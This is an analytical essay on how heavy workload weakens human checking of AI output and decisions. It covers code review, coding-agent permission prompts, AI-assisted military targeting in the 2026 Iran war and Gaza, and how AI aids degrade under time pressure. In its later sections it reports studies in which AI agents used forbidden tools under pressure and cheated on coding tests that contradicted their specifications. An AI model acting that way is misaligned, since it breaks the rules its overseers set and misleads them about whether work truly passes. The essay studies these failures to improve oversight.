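Researchers can use hospital records to partly separate the effects of a heavy workload now from the after-effects of an earlier one. In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) studied about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients around an American teaching hospital and 2,740 admissions there for heart and chest surgery. For each service, they measured the current load and "overwork", meaning how far the load had exceeded its expected level over the preceding hours or days.

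Staff worked faster when they were busier. Porters took about 3% less time per journey when load rose by 20%, and surgical patients went home about 20% sooner when load rose by 10%. Prolonged overwork had the opposite effect. Porters slowed after four hours of unusually heavy demand, and surgical patients stayed longer if they arrived after an unusually full week.

When a queue is near its limit, small changes in pace have a large effect on delays. If 11.5 cases an hour arrive for the reviewer in the earlier example, working 3% faster would cut the average delay from two hours to about 70 minutes, while working 3% slower would raise it to about seven hours. A team that copes well on the first day of a surge could therefore fall far behind later in the week if it slows slightly, even if demand rises no further. Another study of hospitals, *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, found that staff get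 patients through faster as wards fill, but that beyond a certain point stays grow longer again.

In the surgical unit, current load had no clear effect on deaths in hospital. However, an increase of 0.1 in overwork, roughly a week with an extra tenth of the beds full, was associated with a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in the death rate, against a base of 6.8%. The data would fit a rise of anywhere from about half a point to four points. Kc and Terwiesch attribute the additional deaths to tired staff, but they measured how full the beds were, not how tired staff were. A full week can also delay tests and operations.

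Evidence on tiredness among radiologists is mixed. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) cites research in which errors came nearly nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between hours 10 and 12. It also reports that major disagreements over certain complex scans rose from 0.15% on day shifts to 0.23% overnight. By contrast, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Senior colleagues corrected 25% of daytime reports and 22% of night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

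A Dutch team looked at radiologists' workload on the days when 49 diagnostic errors happened. It averaged 121%, with 100% marking the start of overload for that radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team finds work overload is major cause of diagnostic errors*. Errors did not become more common later in the day, which suggests that the number of scans did more harm than the hours already worked. But 15 of the 49 errors happened on days below 100%, so capping workload at that level would not have prevented them.

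### A company that doubled its output

Software provides the best recent evidence on AI output, because the tools that store code also record who reviewed it. Programmers submit each proposed change, or pull request, for a colleague to approve. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to complete twice as many changes each. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

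The company reached its target after ten months. By then about 90% of changes were labeled AI-written, and the total number of changes was 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The typical change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
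| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review containing a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Percentages understate the increase in changes without a human reviewer because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. The number without a human reviewer rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

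The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after reviewers' workload doubled, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers had a fixed amount of careful review to give and just clicked "approve" on the rest. Approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. Still, it would be odd if a smaller share of changes had needed comments just as the workload doubled.

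Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI's work more than their colleagues'. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Automation bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline in checking. The surge in volume is a simpler explanation, because it reduced the review that all code received, whoever wrote it.

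Code review shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues' finding that many AI-generated changes get no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code came from AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024.

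*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a disagreement among developers. Some see human review as the bottleneck, while others want people accountable at every step. The software firm StrongDM includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in the instructions for its own agents.

### What reverts can show

If human review had been catching serious errors, its decline should have caused visible damage. He et al. looked for that damage in reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, and found that they fell slightly as a share of all changes.

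An error leads to a revert only if it gets past review, someone notices it and traces it to a particular change, and the team decides to undo the change instead of patching it. The revert share can therefore stay flat while more errors get past review, if people also become slower to notice them. In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. Review catches 40, and the team later notices and reverts five of the other ten, for a revert share of 0.5%. The company then makes 3,000 changes, 150 of them faulty, and hurried review catches 60. If the team notices and reverts only 15 of the other 90, the revert share is still 0.5%, although errors now get through three times as often per change.

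But the example works only if the share of faults the team notices falls steeply, from a half to a sixth. If the team had still noticed half, the revert share would have tripled. The flat share is therefore evidence against a large, sudden rise in faults that break a product within days, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. It is weak evidence about security holes that nobody has attacked yet, or code that works but that nobody at the company understands.

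Counting bug fixes could reveal some faults that counting reverts misses. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all changes grew 1.8 times, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI. In the two weeks after completing an AI-written change, a developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. This is weak reassurance, because a fix might have come later or from someone else.

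Even if quality did hold steady, we would not know why. The AI may have written better code than people did, the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed, or the lost human comments may have been mostly about style. Only the last would mean that human review had never caught many errors. The neuroradiology department had a better check, in which radiologists re-read three randomly chosen scans per shift. This can turn up errors that nobody has complained about. A software company could do the same with a sample of finished changes.

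### Permission requests

Coding agents also ask people to check their actions one at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. This is management by consent, repeated dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

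Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

Tests with planted dangers are more informative. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replace the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but let through six that testers refused.

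Anthropic used the result to justify making the automated check its default. The test probably understates how well people check commands, because the testers knew they were in a test environment and had no work of their own to lose. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also does not report the share of harmless commands that the automated check blocked in this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

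Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. They may have grown tired, or they may have learned from experience that requests are nearly always safe, which rest would not undo. It may also be that the people who got through 50 requests were quicker to click from the start. The experiment planted only one danger per session, so it can't show whether people would have stayed alert if they had met more.

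Rare errors also make poor checking hard to detect. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (2019) cites an error rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality, but about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal. Similarly, if an aid errs once in a hundred cases, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time without catching a single error. The more accurate the aid becomes, the more cases an employer needs to inspect to tell a careful reviewer from one who has stopped checking.

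False alarms are a separate burden. A reviewer of code or scans finds most cases sound, but each permission request interrupts the user with a warning that something might be wrong. If one request in 200 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, the user spends about 33 minutes reading for every dangerous request. Many users have decided that the reading is not worth the time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the people who use the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without a permission request.

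Removing needless requests would reduce this burden without making dangerous commands more common, so users might still expect everything to be safe. There is a hint that it would help, though. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, the same population of users rejects it 39% of the time. People have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, including differences of taste, but they evidently read some of what the agent asks them to approve.

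## Human review of AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officers used AI to help prepare their strikes. On the first morning, American missiles hit a primary school. Officials say people made every final decision, so the dispute since has been about how much those people could check. They were in a hurry, but they also relied on a record that was wrong.

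### What the software did

The main system was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to attack each target and proposed a route and weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that the AI has detected, compares ways of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike. Maven therefore had much autonomy in analysing information, but a person had to approve the action, an arrangement known as management by consent.

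Accounts differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets.

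Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the American campaign, said that AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026). Defense One also reports that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets. Cooper said that people made the final decisions. Pentagon officials have since repeated that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Even if these statements are true, they don't establish what people checked before they approved a strike.

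### A thousand targets a day

If the military worked through 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the average gap between finishing one target and the next was 86 seconds. The review of each target could have taken more or less time than that. The ten seconds per casualty in Ten Second Triage is also an average gap, between one casualty and the next.

If *n* reviewers each work *h* hours on *N* targets, the average review time per target is

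*n* × *h* / *N*

Two hundred reviewers working ten hours each could spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets, while fifty reviewers working the same hours could spend only half an hour on each. We can therefore infer very little about review time from the number of targets without knowing how many reviewers there were and how long each worked.

Much of the work also happens before the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes target lists that CENTCOM has built over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If this final review takes 36 hours and 1,000 targets leave the process each day, about 1,500 are under review at any moment, which is possible with enough people.

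Dividing the available time by the number of targets makes sense for any step that one person has to do alone. A senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, a summary of CNN's reporting. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have at most 86 seconds for each. Ten officers splitting the same targets and working 12 hours a day for ten days would have 72 minutes for each.

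Harici reports that CENTCOM had cut its team of specialists in preventing civilian deaths from ten to a single full-time employee before the war. The Pentagon's central office for the same work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). One specialist who spread a 12-hour day over 1,000 targets would have 43 seconds for each, so that person can't have seriously reviewed most of them that day.

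### The school at Minab

The missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). American forces were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. Four months after the strike, the government had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026). Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

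Counts of the dead vary:

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students |
| Michigan Public | At least 165 civilians |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 people |

The ambassador's figure comes from Reuters (2026) and the UN mission's from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some of the confusion may be over the number 168, which state media gave as the number of children killed and a UN communication in July gave as the minimum for everyone killed. The mission's count has the advantage of coming from neither side in the war.

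Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard. But Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that CENTCOM created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information.

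One analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, but did so in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The military built that database in the 1980s, and people still enter much of the information by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

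The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared, so a careful look should have shown the fence and a second entrance. The age of the images therefore can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the label in the database mattered more, since someone who believes they are looking at a naval base has little reason to read a new fence as the edge of a playground.

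### Warnings and optional checks

Both the old database and its replacement displayed warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

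Analysts ran out of time while updating thousands of records. According to Harici, they began with moving targets and places that posed an immediate threat to American forces, and left fixed sites such as the Minab base for later. This order was sensible for finding missile launchers before they moved, but poor for protecting civilians, because the people inside a building can change and an old record won't show it.

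Two other checks might have caught the mistake. The first is target vetting, an optional review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone started this review, though a former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. The second is a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Reviewers normally request it only after noticing something odd, so it gives little protection against errors that look normal. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested a comparison at Minab.

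### Speed or bad records

Defense One argued in March that the strike showed Maven moving targeting faster than people could validate the steps. That same month, officials told The New York Times that the cause was unlikely to be new technology and more likely to be ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti suggested that AI might even have prevented the strike, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

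Later reporting makes both accounts look too simple. CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the warnings out of haste, which supports the argument about speed. But the haste they describe came from the demand for targets as the war began, and commanders without AI could have felt it too.

In October Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the military's internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target for the first day, when military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site. These claims are anonymous and secondhand, and a published investigation would be stronger evidence. Still, Bloomberg's sources had seen something of the review, while Albergotti's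 spoke less than three weeks after the strike.

The explanations are compatible. An old record may have created the error, Maven may have passed it on, and hurried commanders may have waived the update that would have exposed it. To find out how much each factor contributed, investigators would need to know what would have happened if that factor had been different.

Investigators could start with access logs, which may show whether Maven or an older list first proposed the site, who opened its file before the strike, and for how long. If several people studied the file for an hour and found nothing wrong, a shortage of time was probably not the main problem. Speed becomes a better explanation if nobody opened it, though negligence would leave the same record. Investigators could also compare the error rate among targets whose warnings commanders bypassed with the rate among targets that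 analysts had updated.

An experiment could better separate the effects of haste from those of a faulty record. Researchers would give experienced reviewers the original Minab file mixed in with many sound ones. Some reviewers would have ten minutes per file and others a whole day, and half of each group would also get a current satellite image. If the image helped at either speed and the extra time alone did not, the fault lay in the record. If reviewers with a day found the error even without the image, haste contributed more to the mistake.

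The Pentagon already has some of this evidence. According to lawmakers, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM has kept it since. Cohen writes that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review and was taking time because the failures went back years. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

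### Testimony and changes to Maven

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Critics at the hearing warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports the first point better than the second, because human approval failed to stop the strike, but it is uncertain how far the AI's speed was responsible.

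A Pentagon memo in March made Maven a "program of record", which secures stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every regional command was already using Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that the Pentagon has sped up the path from data to strike without any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

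CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have also made dozens of changes to the system since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still can't correct the official database. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

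Checking public sources is the most promising of these changes, because a school's website does not depend on the military's records. Reuters found archived copies of the Minab school's site, and a scan of Iranian business listings also found the school. Software could search such sources for every target, and people could examine any mismatches with military records.

Commanders had warnings in February and went ahead anyway. They could disregard a new warning too, unless the system holds the target back until someone clears it with recent evidence. But flagging more targets may do less good, because if there are too many, reviewers may start clearing them as readily as programmers approve Claude Code's requests.

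### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried review of AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites media investigations that found too little corroboration of AI-recommended targets in Gaza.

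The twenty-second figure is a direct estimate of how long one person spent on one target, so it avoids the mistake of dividing targets by hours. But it comes from a few anonymous officers and has been officially denied, and settling the matter would require logs of the reviews. If the officers are right, what reviewers checked was as much of a problem as how little time they spent checking it. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but even ten minutes spent on that check couldn't reveal that a man is a civilian.

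### Checking a record against itself

Lijo's curve for the search for errors assumes that the reviewer will find any error eventually. Suppose instead that only a share *q* of errors leaves a trace in the evidence the reviewer consults. The catch rate is then

*q* × (1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*))

and no amount of checking time *V* can raise it above *q*. A reviewer who compares Maven's recommendation with the database behind it will find a naval base in both. For errors like this one, *q* is close to zero, and an hour's review is worth no more than a minute's.

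Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all use the same record. Three independent checks that each catch 60% of errors would together miss only 6.4%, but if all three relied on the same stale entry, they would all miss its errors, and the third approval would make people more confident in it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. At Minab, the database gave them one reason to do so, its age, but that reason applied to many other sites too.

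Examining independent evidence need not take long. If looking at a current satellite image and searching public sources took ten minutes per site, 14 people could check 1,000 sites in one 12-hour day, or about 167 hours of work in total. Ten minutes is a guess, and some sites would take far longer. But Albergotti describes thousands of people working on target lists, and the school had been separate from the base for about ten years.

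## How the AI's own reliability changes under pressure

Giving an AI more authority in a surge helps only if it makes fewer errors under those conditions than hurried people do. Suppose a nurse errs in 5% of cases on a quiet night and 15% in a surge, while an aid errs in 8% on quiet nights. Comparing the aid's 8% with the nurse's 15% would be misleading, because the aid's error rate may also rise in a surge. If it rises to 20%, letting the aid decide would increase errors.

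An AI aid can become less reliable because it has less computing time, the cases are unfamiliar, or someone tells it to hurry. Its errors may also occur all at once, which matters even if the average error rate stays the same.

### Less time to think

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes time. Developers can limit the length of this text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives one model's scores on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, under different token limits.

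| Limit on thinking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No thinking at all | 68.9% |
| 1,024 tokens | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 tokens | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 tokens | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 tokens | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 tokens | 76.0% |

Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, fell from 72% to 53% on basic maths when limited to 1,024 tokens, according to *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025). It did worse with a short time to think than with none, presumably because the limit often cut it off before it had worked out an answer. People, by contrast, usually gain a little accuracy from a little more time. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), answering directly beat thinking at every limit tested where both had the same budget. A system that is short of time should therefore probably switch to direct answers instead of cutting its reasoning short.

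Newer models face the same tradeoff. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judge simulated laboratory samples from a few noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample earned one point, and accepting a bad one lost one. With no deadline, thinking reduced the model's average shortfall relative to the best possible decision from 0.27 points to 0.06.

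They then added a deadline of 2.1 seconds, after which the system rejected the sample automatically. With this deadline, thinking delivered less than half as much value as answering directly. The late answers would have been worth about five times as much as the ones that arrived on time, because the model tended to think longest where thinking helped most. A repeat on 300 new samples did not reproduce the ranking of the two modes, so it is uncertain which is better at that deadline. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a small shortfall in both modes, 0.06 with direct answers and 0.05 with thinking, and the difference could be due to chance.

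A surge in cases can also slow the AI down, because all the cases share the same computers. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output tripled, but each answer came out at about half the speed and some started later. The share of answers in thinking mode that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. An operator who watched only total output would have missed the delays. More processors would solve this, and a hospital can probably rent them faster than it can find nurses, but it has to arrange the rental beforehand.

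Models can also divide their thinking badly when they receive many cases in one request. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions with one token limit for the whole exam. Five open models seriously attempted 80% of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40% in the longest. They worked mostly in the order the questions appeared, almost regardless of how many points each was worth. Telling them to plan raised the share attempted in the longest exams to 54%, but they still did not favour the questions worth more points.

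An aid that behaved this way with a list of casualties would spend the most reasoning on whoever came first. These models are well behind the best of late 2026. A simple remedy is to send each question separately. When Fan and colleagues did this with the 20 questions, giving each an equal share of the tokens, scores were five points higher on average.

Training a system to account for its own thinking time may also help. In toy tasks described in *Engagement Process* (2026), a system trained as if thinking took no time missed its deadline in 88.9% of real-time runs. Another, trained with thinking time counted, learned to save slow thinking for cases with time to spare.

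### Unfamiliar patients

Emergencies often bring cases unlike those an aid has handled before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used aid that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study compared the third week before each hospital's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

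Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that can't fully explain the rise in alerts. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have amounted to 14% of the smaller patient total. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from newly ill patients or from the model misclassifying COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures can't distinguish between these two causes.

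The alerts took up staff time whether or not they were right. If each took five minutes to check, the extra 410 would have taken staff about 34 hours a day across the 24 hospitals, just as those hospitals faced a new disease. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses said there were too many. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals' sepsis routines assume a bacterial infection.

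Turning such an aid off also means losing its benefits. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies and links alert systems to a 19% lower risk of death. These systems seem worth having in ordinary times despite frequent false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, for example, describes a model that caught 62% of cases and gave six false alerts for every true one.

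Staff can tell a current language model about a new disease in a few sentences, which they can't do with a fixed scoring formula. But the model may still judge the new patients poorly, even if it has a good record with the old ones.

### Telling an agent to hurry

An AI agent, which takes actions instead of only answering questions, may also break rules when it is told that time is short. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces. Each agent had an approved tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions described the harm the forbidden tool would do. The approved tool always returned an error. Up to 12 messages then raised the pressure step by step, in some runs by bringing the deadline closer.

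The models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.4% by the end of the messages about time pressure. By then, OpenAI's o3 used it in 12.6% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81.8%. Other kinds of pressure, such as financial trouble or the threat of replacement, had similar effects, with averages between 43% and 49%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the rules prohibited the tool.

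The 28-point rise probably overstates the effect of a deadline. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first pressure message, but a full run could last 156 turns, which gave the agent many more chances to give up on a tool that never worked. On average, 23% of a model's rule-breaking happened at the first and mildest level of pressure. A fairer comparison would include another group of agents that received 12 neutral messages over the same number of turns.

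*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) also mixed urgency with other obstacles. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's compliance with the rules fell from 71% to 55%, while its task success rose from 61% to 69%. In one task, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule against flying, and no train would arrive in time. The agent decided to book a flight when the request was urgent and refused when it was not. This suggests that urgency matters, but it is a single example.

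Newer models seem less sensitive to stated deadlines. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gave seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, workplace dilemmas with five levels of pressure, one of them a shortage of time. The models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the instructions asked them to assume human impulses such as stress, they chose a shortcut in 64 of 700.

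However, models do not reliably do what they say they would do. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of coding tasks whose tests contradicted their specifications. The two Claude models never cheated on those tasks. Pressure had no clear effect on cheating, though it came from repeated failure or a threat of shutdown, not a deadline. Adding one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 further attempts. Unclear instructions therefore caused more cheating than pressure did, and a hospital can write clear ones before a surge begins.

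Developers may still need to convey urgency, because agents can be bad at tracking time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed the fewest deals when they were told the time limit only at the start. A countdown helped, and a reminder at every turn to act with urgency helped more. Such reminders resemble the messages in PropensityBench, so anyone who uses them should check that they don't lead the agent to cut corners.

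### Twenty errors or a thousand

If an aid handles 1,000 cases in a surge and errs in 2% of them on average, the expected number of errors is 20. The actual number will vary more from surge to surge if errors tend to occur together than if they occur independently.

| How errors occur | Average per surge | Most surges | A bad surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case fails independently | 20 | 12 to 29 errors | 40 or more, in fewer than one surge in 20,000 |
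| 200 similar cases fail together in one surge in ten | 20 | None | 200 errors |
| All 1,000 cases fail together in one surge in fifty | 20 | None | 1,000 errors |

The second row could describe an aid that underestimates lung injuries from explosions because they leave no visible wound. This error wouldn't occur after a train crash, but after a bombing the aid would make it for everybody who stood near the blast. A hospital can keep enough staff in reserve to handle 20 misjudged patients, but hardly enough for 200.

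Different nurses would be less likely to all miss the same injury, though people's errors are not fully independent either, because they share training and protocols. At Minab, for example, several reviewers relied on the same outdated record. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for the problem of many decisions depending on one model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than noisier but independent judges would.

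Adding a second copy of the AI as a checker does little to help. If the errors of *n* checkers have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, together they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

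Using different models helps more, but the gain is limited. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with programs written by different models. A majority vote of five programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

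Shared errors are, however, easier to find. If the aid gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, checking ten random cases against independent evidence has an 89% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 18% if there are 20 scattered errors. Once staff know that the aid misses blast injuries, they can also recheck every patient who was near the bomb, but no such targeted check would catch 20 unrelated mistakes.

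### What the machine does not lose

The case for the AI is still strong, because people's accuracy falls so much under pressure. The radiologists described earlier made more errors per scan on busier shifts. An AI does not tire, and with the same computing time it should read the ninetieth scan as well as the first. In Anthropic's test, the automated check stopped far more of the planted dangers than the human testers did. A model that loses a few points of accuracy in a surge could easily end up more accurate than a person who started ahead of it.

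*GAIN* (2026) compares people and models on dilemmas in which following a rule conflicts with a goal. Various kinds of pressure cut people's compliance with the rule from 72% to between 42% and 52%. GPT-5 responded mainly by referring more decisions to a human, up from 31% to between 54% and 72%. That is safe when a human has time to decide. But in a surge of 1,000 cases, it would send 540 to 720 to staff instead of about 310, leaving them even less time for each one.

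### Testing at surge tempo

A developer who claims that an aid is reliable in a surge should test the whole system at the expected load, including what happens when an answer comes late. Measuring speed and quality separately can mislead. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which half the answers arrive on time and the average answer is worth 0.2 points more than the automatic fallback. Multiplying these figures suggests a gain of 0.1 points per case. But if on-time answers are worth 0.05 points more than the fallback and late ones 0.35, the actual gain is only 0.025.

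The test cases should include kinds of emergency that the developer kept out of training. People should judge the same cases under the same time limit, so that the comparison doesn't favor whichever side had more time. The developer should count how many cases the aid passes back to staff. To measure the effect of a stated deadline, the developer should have agents attempt the same tasks with and without one, for the same number of turns.

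Shared errors are the hardest to test for, because a thousand cases from one surge may amount to a single trial. To show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one surge in ten, a developer would need 29 surges in a row without them. Few hospitals will ever see 29 mass-casualty events, so most of these surges would have to be simulated, and the simulations would have to be more varied than 29 versions of the same bombing.

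## Who should decide as the deadline approaches

Whether a person or a machine is the better decision-maker can change within a second or two during an emergency, as Inagaki showed with a mathematical model of an engine alarm during take-off. So even if people knew exactly how often each errs under pressure, they could not always choose one as better for the whole emergency.

### An engine alarm on the runway

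If an engine fails while an aircraft is speeding down the runway, the pilot can either stop or take off and then make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off, because the aircraft may not be able to stop before the runway ends but can still climb with one engine out.

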